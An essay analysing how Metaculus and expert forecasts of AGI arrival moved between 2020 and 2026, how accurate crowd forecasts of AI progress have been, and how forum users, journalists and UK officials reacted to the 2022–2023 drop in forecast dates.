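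### Why a median drifts later when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and puts the median arrival date ten years away. The yearly chance h then satisfies (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5, so h is about 6.7%. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the yearly chance is still 6.7% and the median is still ten years away. The published date therefore moves a year later for every year without AGI, even though the forecaster hasn't become more sceptical.

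The drift is faster when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The general-AI forecast of October 2025 had a 25% chance of AGI by October 2028, 50% by June 2033 and 75% by June 2045. If October 2028 comes without AGI or any other news, the first 25% of the probability is ruled out. The new median splits the remaining 75% in half, at the 62.5% point of the original forecast, somewhere around 2038. Three years without news would therefore move the median about five years later.

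A forecast date that stays fixed as time passes therefore implies a shorter timeline. In spring 2023 the general-AI median was about eight and a half years away. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and no news, it would have drifted to early 2035 by July 2026. The actual median that month was November 2030, about four years earlier than that projection, even though the forecast looks flat over the period.

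But a date can also stay the same because nobody has come back to change it. Metaculus has a button that re-enters a user's old forecast as a new one, and in *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* it encouraged people to use the button because recent forecasts count for more. On a question about a date, someone who reaffirms "2035" after two years has shortened the expected wait by two years, perhaps without meaning to.

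Accounting for drift also gives a fairer starting point for measuring the drop. The weak-AGI median rose fifteen years, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, and drift accounts for only a year or two of that. A commenter under Leong's post wondered whether the rise reflected disappointment that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. But a reader of the 2023 LessWrong post remembered 2021 as a year of strong results for the view that larger models keep getting better. If the rise was unjustified, part of the 2022 fall merely reversed it.

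The forecast date for weak AGI moved almost seventeen years earlier between March 2022 and spring 2023. If we measure from August 2020 instead and allow for drift, it moved about nine years earlier. That is still a big change, but a little over half the one people were talking about.

### The straight line to October 2025

Drift is one reason to be careful with the straight line that accompanied the March 2023 LessWrong post. The line fell by 5.5 years per year and reached the current date on 9 October 2025. A line from an earlier download of the same data fell by 6.5 years per year and reached the current date about four months sooner.

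A line with that slope and meeting point gives about 2040 for March 2023, when the actual median was about 2033, so the line was already about seven years off at its newest end. The median had risen during 2021 and fallen afterwards, and a straight line can't fit both movements. The commenter Gabe M fitted a steeper line, of 16 years per year, to the forecasts from 2022 onwards. It passes close to 2033 in March 2023, but it implied that AGI was only seven months away. Someone replied to Gabe M that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance.

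Both lines failed for the same reason. For the 16-year-per-year fall to continue, AI would have had to surprise forecasters as much in every later month as it had in 2022, and surprises can't be predicted from a trend. If forecasters had expected AGI in October 2025, they would have moved their dates there at once, leaving no slope to extend. The extrapolation makes sense only if forecasters react so slowly to what they already know that the trend predicts their later updates. Some of them probably were slow, but by October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033.

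The median fell from 2040 to 2031 after October 2022, so the reader who saw a plateau after early 2022 was right that the median flattened but dated the start too early.

### How much should a forecast move?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows how much a rational forecast of a yes-or-no event should move. If the forecast starts at probability p, the expected sum of its squared changes until the event is settled is p(1 − p), regardless of the kind or order of news.

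A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, so the expected square of each change equals the expected increase in the square of the probability. The expected sum of the squared changes is therefore the expected square of the final probability minus p², where p is the starting probability. The final probability is 0 or 1, so its square equals the probability itself, which is p on average. The expected sum is p − p², or p(1 − p).

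If the forecast for "AGI by the end of 2030" is 20%, the expected total of its squared changes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If all the news comes at once, the forecast has a 20% chance of jumping to 100%, a squared change of 0.64, and an 80% chance of dropping to 0%, a squared change of 0.04. The average is 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16. If the forecast instead keeps rising to 30% and returning to 20%, each round trip adds 0.02, so eight of them reach the whole expected total without anyone having learned anything. A forecaster who does this on question after question is reacting to noise.

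*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person could change their probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point in most weeks. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the squares of all its changes are expected to add up to 0.25. A one-point change adds only 0.0001, so the forecast could move by one point every week for 48 years before reaching that total.

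None of this works for a median date, because dates lack the fixed 0-to-1 scale that lets us judge whether a change in a probability is large. Augenblick and Rabin note that repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very suspicious in a probability but ordinary in the expected value of a quantity that could fall anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. They prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could come from a rational forecaster in some situation. A median has even fewer constraints, because it need not equal the average of its possible future values. So nobody can show from the weak-AGI median alone that it moved too much between 2020 and 2023.

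A forecast over dates does, however, contain yes-or-no forecasts, some of which can be read from its quartile dates. In April 2022, the forecast on the general-AI question implied a 25% chance of AGI by 2032. In spring 2023, when the median was October 2031, it implied about 50%. The median had fallen by some fourteen years, while the probability of AGI by 2032 had risen by 25 percentage points. If that rise was steady, the squared changes in probability added up to at most about 0.06, which is about a third of the 0.19 expected over the lifetime of a rational forecast that starts at 25%. The revision was large, but well within what a rational forecaster might make in response to a year of important results.

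This can't show that the forecasters updated rationally, because a single question provides very little evidence either way. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the total movement would have to exceed 2.69, more than ten times the expected amount, to reject rational updating at the usual 95% level from that series alone.

Large sets of questions are more informative. Augenblick and Rabin used forecasts from more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify. In sports betting markets, they found that movement and gains in certainty were nearly equal after removing the quickest price changes. Individuals tend to change their forecasts too much, while prices that combine many people's bets do better. A Metaculus aggregate also combines many people's forecasts, but those people don't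 bet money.

Vasco Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, applied the test to the second half of each question's life for 5,335 Metaculus questions, including 199 on AI. On the AI questions, average movement was 0.0219 and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.0144, so the aggregate moved about 50% more than it should have. Across all questions the excess was about 25%. Grilo could not reject rational updating, since the p-values averaged about 0.4 in both groups. But an average of p-values from single questions is a weak test, for the same reason that a single question is, and could easily miss a modest tendency to overreact. The sample also seems to include questions about dates and quantities, rescaled from 0 to 1, which the theory doesn't cover. On balance, the figures weakly suggest overreaction on AI but don't establish it.

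Overreaction may also depend on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from an experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If Metaculus users behave the same way, the forecast date will move too much after minor announcements and too little after major ones. The weak-AGI median gained eight weeks between 19 and 22 June 2022, which looks like an overreaction of this kind, since three quiet days justify a drift of about three days.

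### Could forecasters have seen the drop coming?

The crowd also badly misjudged its own future forecasts in the side question about top forecasters. Participants had expected May 2035. The actual answer was eleven months earlier than their lower quartile date, so they had given a date that early perhaps a 20% chance. That error would be reasonable for a forecast made two years ahead, but it is harder to excuse because participants could still revise their forecasts in late April 2022, when the live weak-AGI median had already reached January 2032. Either they expected the median to move later again, or most of them never returned to the question.

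In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that such mistakes are common and avoidable. He was writing about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to dates. A person who expects to be more worried next year should already be more worried now. Many people became more worried when they tried GPT-4, even though they could have predicted that someone would soon release a model like it.

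Carlsmith used himself as an example. He had once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so his 5% was too low. He describes a gap between head and gut. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he first used the latest ones, part of him was still surprised and thought "fire alarm".

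A forecaster in 2021 could have done the same exercise with a date. Suppose she thought there was a 70% chance that a model as good as PaLM would appear within a year, and that her AGI date would be 2033 if it did and 2047 if it didn't. Her date should already have been around 2037, the weighted average of the two. This calculation is exact for averages and only approximate for medians. If she said 2047 anyway and moved to 2033 when PaLM appeared, about ten of the fourteen years in her revision were overdue.

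A predictable change in a forecast can be rational. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. After one mile, a sign will tell you if there isn't one. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You can predict that this will probably rise to 10%, because there will probably be no sign. But there is also a 20% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average remains 8%. Similarly, a rational median date for AGI will usually move slightly later and occasionally jump earlier when a laboratory announces something important, so a long run of small moves in one direction doesn't prove that a forecast is irrational.

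A rational forecaster should never give more than a 50% chance that their probability for an event will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The forecast chance of general AI by 2032 rose from 25% to about 50% in the year after April 2022. A rational forecaster could have given that rise nearly a 50% chance beforehand. For someone who started at 2%, reaching 50% would have been a 25-fold increase, which they should have given at most a 4% chance.

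How predictable the news of 2022 and 2023 was depends on how closely a person followed AI. Carlsmith points out that by 2020 at the latest, researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that this didn't help most people, because AI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. The reader argued that people could learn only through direct access that GPT-4 worked and IBM's much-advertised Watson did not, so for most of them the evidence was only a few months old.

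If so, much of the drop was news that had reached forecasters late. That is a reason to doubt the 2021 dates, but not the later ones. Carlsmith explicitly says he is not arguing for sticking to old numbers, and that someone who finds theirs were far too low should just say "oops" and change them. When a crowd corrects an old mistake all at once, its forecast will move sharply even if nothing important happened that month, so the size of a drop is a poor guide to how urgent the situation has become.

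## How accurate have crowd forecasts of AI progress been?

Metaculus's two AGI questions are still open, so nobody can score their forecasts yet. The nearest substitute is the record on smaller AI questions that have resolved, such as how well a model would do on a particular test by a particular date.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new model by June. If it does, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, her score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

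A forecaster's Brier score depends on the questions as well as her skill. If events she puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, she averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on them. On events that happen only 10% of the time, she could average a lower (better) score of 0.09 just by knowing that rate and forecasting 10% each time.

### The Metaculus record on AI

One reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* dismissed Metaculus's AGI forecasts as no more reliable than chance. In reply, Vasco Grilo listed the Community Prediction's average Brier scores at different times before questions resolved.

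| Time before resolution | AI questions | Score on AI | All questions | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| One month | 40 | 0.205 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| Six months | 21 | 0.240 | 777 | 0.127 |
| One year | 13 | 0.254 | 334 | 0.145 |

Forecasting a year ahead, the crowd did slightly worse on AI questions than someone who always said 50% would have. AI questions may be harder, but an uneven mix of yes and no answers probably doesn't explain the gap between AI questions and the full set. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, scored a hypothetical forecaster who knows only how often earlier questions in the same category resolved yes. That forecaster gets 0.248 on AI questions and 0.247 on all questions.

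Thirteen questions are so few, though, that bad luck could easily produce a score of 0.254. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 70% to the likelier answer on each question. She should expect about four misses and a score of about 0.21. But if the questions were independent, she would still have about a one-in-six chance of at least six misses, and six misses would give her 0.27. AI questions usually aren't independent, because one good model can settle several at once, and that makes an unlucky score more likely.

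Metaculus also calculates the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result further from 50%. It scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions. Again the sample is tiny, but the difference matters because the AGI dates people quote come from the Community Prediction.

Metaculus (2023) responded to doubts about its AI record with a larger study by three of its staff. On 64 yes/no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. These scores are averages over the whole time each question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer is often nearly clear, so they don't contradict Grilo's figure for a year ahead. The researchers also simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right, and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible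 with both perfect calibration and moderate miscalibration.

The study's other half covers 88 forecasts of dates and quantities, so it is closer to the AGI questions. The researchers scored these by turning each one into many yes/no forecasts ("by 2024", "by 2025" and so on) and averaging the Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole range, and luck can't plausibly explain the gap. But Metaculus counted questions about funding, legislation and the popularity of research fields as AI questions, and its researchers warned that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular one.

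### Too fast or too slow?

None of these scores measures whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines this. Prieto's employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts had no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

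Prieto doubted that some of the overestimates were very relevant to AI. One set of questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. He also noted that most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In later results, forecasters tended more clearly to underestimate AI progress. Of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached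 in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models account for all four results, so the superforecasters in effect made one big mistake four times. The numbers would be much stronger evidence against the superforecasters if the results were independent. The same participants weren't simply pessimistic about new technology in general, since they expected too much of climate technology. They predicted that machines would be removing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

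The superforecasters, who gave the later AGI date, were also further off on the benchmarks than the other group. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the benchmark results alone don't show that the later date is worse. Individual participants in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Forecasts made since 2025

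At least one crowd did not consistently underestimate AI progress. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey that the newsletter AI Digest had publicised, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a programming benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

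Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. That second error matters to anyone hoping for a public alarm, because public concern lagged even though AI advanced about as fast as the respondents had expected.

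A broader group did worse. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, joined the panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own and others' forecasts against 18 months of progress.

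| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
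| AI solves a major open maths problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two rows were more aggressive than those of most panellists, so the others missed by even more. He judged that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and that experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far.

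Todd attributes part of his error to uncertainty about which of two trends would hold. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued. In three of his formal forecasts for the panel, the outcome fell within his interval, and in the two that missed, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd is scoring a debate in which he took a side, but he is also hard on himself. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar reward, by December 2027, and it solved one in September 2026.

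*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This has since happened, which is consistent with the forecast, but a reader who planned for 2040 would have been fourteen years late.

### A bet against an alarm

In April 2022, the month when the AGI dates fell so sharply, a LessWrong user called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The user saw a chance of more than 30% that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), thought this strongly overstated and worried that it would lead to something hasty. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by 1 January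 2026:

- AI scores above 80% on every one of the 57 tasks in MMLU.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS.
- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away about as fast as a person, without breaking any.
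- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The proposers offered the bet at even odds, along with a version with a 2030 deadline at three to one in their own favour. The user who had raised the alarm retracted the post and praised the bet as a more constructive reply. Two people accepted.

Matthew Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither had strictly lost yet, but both thought they would. In an earlier retrospective, Barnett had reviewed the list of seven items and was shocked at how poorly he had chosen them. He had believed that MATH was full of difficult problems because of a low score, but that score came from a small, old model. When he looked at the dataset, he judged about 80% of the problems to be routine. The computing power requirement would have been met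 if the existing trend had continued. He still stood by the item about dishes.

The bet was a weaker test of the alarm than it may seem. Several readers pointed out that someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still decline the 2030 version, which had a positive expected return only for people more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would be met. People who expect a catastrophe also have little use for winnings that arrive just before it. Barnett himself changed his mind much less about AGI than about the benchmarks, because he expected regulation, war and other factors to delay the effects of impressive programs on the world. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.

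### The expert panel's 2050

The same distinction explains much of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the organisers asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters gave the same median probability and a median year of 2047.

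The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the two medians come from separate answers. The experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, while Metaculus's mid-2026 forecast gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036.

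LEAP's definition is much more demanding in most ways. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's general-AI question has no cost limit, and a single success is enough on some of its tasks. A laboratory could satisfy it with a system that is too unreliable or expensive to replace an accountant. But LEAP's definition doesn't require robotics, so an AI could also meet it without resolving the Metaculus question, which requires assembling a model Ferrari.

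Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. One result suggests that the panellists may underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey wave, they predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, testers had measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress that the panel had expected to take about eight months appeared in less than three weeks. But a large error about 2026 doesn't tell us how far to adjust the 2050 forecast.

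### Can AI do better?

AI systems have recently become very good forecasters themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

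The first result compares new systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they do best in teams. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that none of the benchmark's 527 entrants, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots in every comparison up to May 2026. Still, the trend is clear, and the AI systems are at least close to the best humans on questions that resolve within months.

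AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that summer that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts regard this run of misses as one correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect the method, because good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which works badly if the pace keeps changing. The second explanation seems more likely to me, given how many years the misses have gone on, but the two are hard to separate while all the evidence comes from one boom.

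### An alarm that rings late

Forecasters' accuracy over months is also weak evidence of their accuracy over years. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. People in both groups can predict next year's benchmarks and still disagree about what those benchmarks will lead to. Grilo's tally contained one AI question that had been open for three years before it resolved, while the median forecast for general AI is about four years away.

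Questions that ask when something will happen can also bias the record, because they resolve only once it has happened. Early arrivals are therefore scored first, which makes forecasts look too slow. The weak-AGI question has passed its spring 2023 median without resolving, so that forecast erred in the other direction. Most of the evidence for underestimation comes from questions about a score on a fixed date, which this bias doesn't affect.

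On those questions, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Suppose an official in late 2022 had decided to prepare for any of the tournament's four AI results that forecasters gave at least a 20% chance. She would have prepared for three based on the experts' forecasts, but only one based on the superforecasters', which cleared the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point. Neither group gave the Olympiad result a 20% chance. With a 5% threshold, she would have prepared for all four based on the experts' forecasts and three based on the superforecasters'. But if forecasters are well calibrated, 19 in 20 events they give a 5% chance don't happen, so she would also have prepared for many that didn't.

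If forecasters are slow to recognize AI progress, the lack of an alarming forecast is a poor reason to wait. This concern applies most directly to Metaculus's AGI questions, which consist largely of the kind of test on which forecasters have underestimated progress. It applies less clearly to LEAP's definition, which depends on cost and performance across the whole economy. There is less evidence on forecasts of these measures, but apart from revenue, results have been closer to what forecasters expected.

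## Who noticed the 2022–2023 drop, and what did they do?

Users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that share many readers, reacted first. Most of them already worried about AI, so they should have been the most likely to act on a nearer date.

### A call for an alarm, and its retraction

By 8 April 2022, a LessWrong user had published the post now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), which prompted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. The user relied on three results from the previous week, including PaLM, and did not mention Metaculus. Leong reported the drop in the Metaculus date on 12 April, two days after the user retracted the post. The loudest reaction that month was therefore a response to the papers that probably also moved the forecast, not to the forecast itself.

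The user wanted effective altruists to switch together to advocacy among AI experts, who would then press for limits on the use of computing power. The user wanted the message to reach nearly every major laboratory in the United States, Britain and China. In the comments, the user added that governments could monitor the chip supply to stop anyone from acquiring enough for a data centre, and that a stigma like the one on human experimentation could deter researchers. The user thought these measures would easily delay AGI by a decade.

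The user asked who "pulls the EA-world fire alarm" in practice and suggested Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time. A commenter replied that Karnofsky seemed to have a conflict of interest.

The user said the post was meant less to convince doubters than to help people who already agreed coordinate, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does. But several readers did not see why these particular papers were so important, and the user declined to explain in detail, partly for lack of time and partly for fear of giving irresponsible readers a research plan. One reader answered that if so little time really was left, the whole movement needed that explanation. A forecasting platform avoids this problem because people can publish and discuss a date without revealing how to build anything.

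The most common complaint was that there was no plan. A reader who spent time around the movement's leaders offered to advocate for a workable strategy but could not find one in the post. They feared that the movement would "spend our chips" and achieve nothing. The user had argued that crying wolf was not a danger, because the effects of these systems on society would be obvious within three years even without a catastrophe.

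Another reader was more afraid that the alarm would succeed, because governments trying to look as if they were doing everything possible would rush into badly aimed bans. Those bans would move power from researchers to agencies over which effective altruists had no influence. Others doubted that rival powers would hold back. The user replied that nobody gains by building an AI that kills its builder too, but a commenter pointed out that countries would be racing to build very useful systems just short of that level of danger.

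On 10 April the user retracted the call, apologised for a "rash and ill-conceived" post and explained that it had mainly expressed exasperation. The user reasoned that an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful joint effort the situation needed, and that it wasn't clear an AGI built with these methods would improve itself very quickly, which was the main danger such an alarm was meant to warn of. The user still stood by the estimate of when roughly human-level AI might arrive.

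As in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the decision did not depend on the number of years left. The user kept the same estimate but gave up on the action, largely because of how other people would respond. The user had also become less sure how dangerous the resulting AI would be, so the parallel is inexact. A later commenter thought the alarm had been "entirely warranted", even though the plan would not have helped.

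### The week after Leong's first post

Leong concluded from the new Metaculus date that people should prepare for short timelines, for instance by speeding up work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) "in so far as this is possible". He did not say who should do this or what they should give up for it. The post received 40 points and a handful of comments. The commenters discussed the resolution criteria and the influx of new forecasters, but none of them took up his recommendation.

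Scott Alexander's column in Astral Codex Ten gave the drop a much larger audience on 18 April. "Everyone's been talking about this Metaculus question," he wrote, but he was not sure the forecasters were right to cut the expected wait from about twenty years to ten. He could think of four or five results from the past decade that had been just as exciting.

Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because the people around them hold it. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had announced early that month that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Alexander thought the announcement's emotional framing had affected readers more than any new content in it, and he included himself among those who were "kind of panicky". If he was right about the cascade, the Metaculus date partly reflected this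 community's fear, so its members could not treat the date as independent confirmation of that fear.

Alexander's "everyone" was also a fairly small group. The next day Gaensbauer wrote that several hundred people in effective altruism seemed to have become convinced that smarter-than-human AI was much closer than they had thought. He had read the opinions of dozens of them, and they had "almost never provided" numbers, so the belief that AI was close had evidently spread further than the forecast dates. He did not follow the forecasting sites himself, and asked whether anyone knew of a source with estimates.

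The blogger at New Savanna, a more distant reader, found the date funny and called it "the apocalypse". The same post quotes a 2020 magazine article by the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within fifteen years, or by 2035. A Metaculus date of 2032 or 2033, for a much easier test, would not have alarmed them much.

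### The replies of March 2023

The next March, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, which reported new forecasts of weak AGI in a little over two years and general AI in about ten. He called the forecasts "concerning" and asked whether this was the fire alarm, but this time he recommended nothing. The post got 27 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a copy on LessWrong got 29 points and 14 comments. One LessWrong commenter remarked that most governments had never heard of Metaculus, and the discussion turned into the quarrel over what "fire alarm" meant.

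People on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly argued about whether the dates deserved any attention. Guy Raveh, the reader who considered them no more reliable than chance, downvoted the post because he thought nobody should defer to them. Gabriel Mukobi saw them as a rough average of what informed people think. He agreed that readers shouldn't defer to them, but thought it useful to know how that average had changed. Vasco Grilo pointed out that the research group Epoch had used Metaculus in its review of AI timelines. Among forecasts based on judgement, Epoch gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than it gave Karnofsky and less than it gave Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records.

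The user titotal made a rival forecast that AGI would not arrive within ten years and that an AI bubble would burst, as the dot-com bubble had, once people noticed how badly deep learning did without enormous amounts of data. A reader returned in November 2025 to say this forecast still looked good, although that was before AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

Greg Colbourn thought the alarm had started ringing years earlier, at DeepMind in 2017 or at OpenAI in 2020. He wrote that it was already deafening to some people and that he badly wanted to do something to shut it off.

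Titotal thought the date was wrong and Colbourn thought it was nothing new, so neither changed their mind. Forecasts are most useful to readers who are unsure and willing to trust a crowd's estimate, and few such readers seem to have been on the forum. None of the replies on either site proposed a specific step in response to the new dates.

### Journalists, officials and members of Parliament

By then the forecasts had reached people outside the forums. Max Roser runs Our World in Data, a website that explains long-run trends with charts. He included the Metaculus forecast in an article about when human-level AI might arrive. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, republished it in February 2023 as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). The article used such estimates to show how far people disagreed,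 and the summary at the top of the Forum's version mentions "significant disagreement" about how and when human-level AI will come. A reader could reasonably conclude that nobody knows, which is true, and not be very alarmed.

The Decoder, a trade publication about AI, ran a story about the dates themselves that spring. Its journalist stressed how quickly the forecasts had changed, each by about 25 years. The headline referred to "human-like AI by 2026", although 2026 was the date for the weak-AGI question. The article explains the difference, but people who read only the headline saw the earlier date attached to something like the harder test.

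The clearest government use of these forecasts was in Britain. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the Government Office for Science interviewed more than fifty experts and wrote a background paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). In one paragraph on AGI timing, the officials noted that surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put the 50% date for human-level AI between 2040 and 2068, and added that "some public surveys and prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". A footnote cites Metaculus's weak-AGI question, which they had looked at in October 2023.

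At least one government knew about Metaculus seven months after the LessWrong reader's remark, though the reader had said "most governments" and may well have been right. The officials cited the easier question as a forecast of AGI without mentioning its test, and they left out the forecast date, which had been January 2026 that spring. A minister who read the paragraph would have learned only that forecasts on some websites put AGI earlier than the professors did.

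The officials also gave reasons for not relying on such numbers. They called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates how fast technology will advance, can draw on too narrow a group of experts, and works better alongside qualitative judgement. The experts they had interviewed gave dates for a first AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The officials warned that many of the people who thought AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. That is a good reason to discount company executives' predictions, but it presumably applies to few Metaculus users. The officials did not discuss whether the platform therefore deserved more weight.

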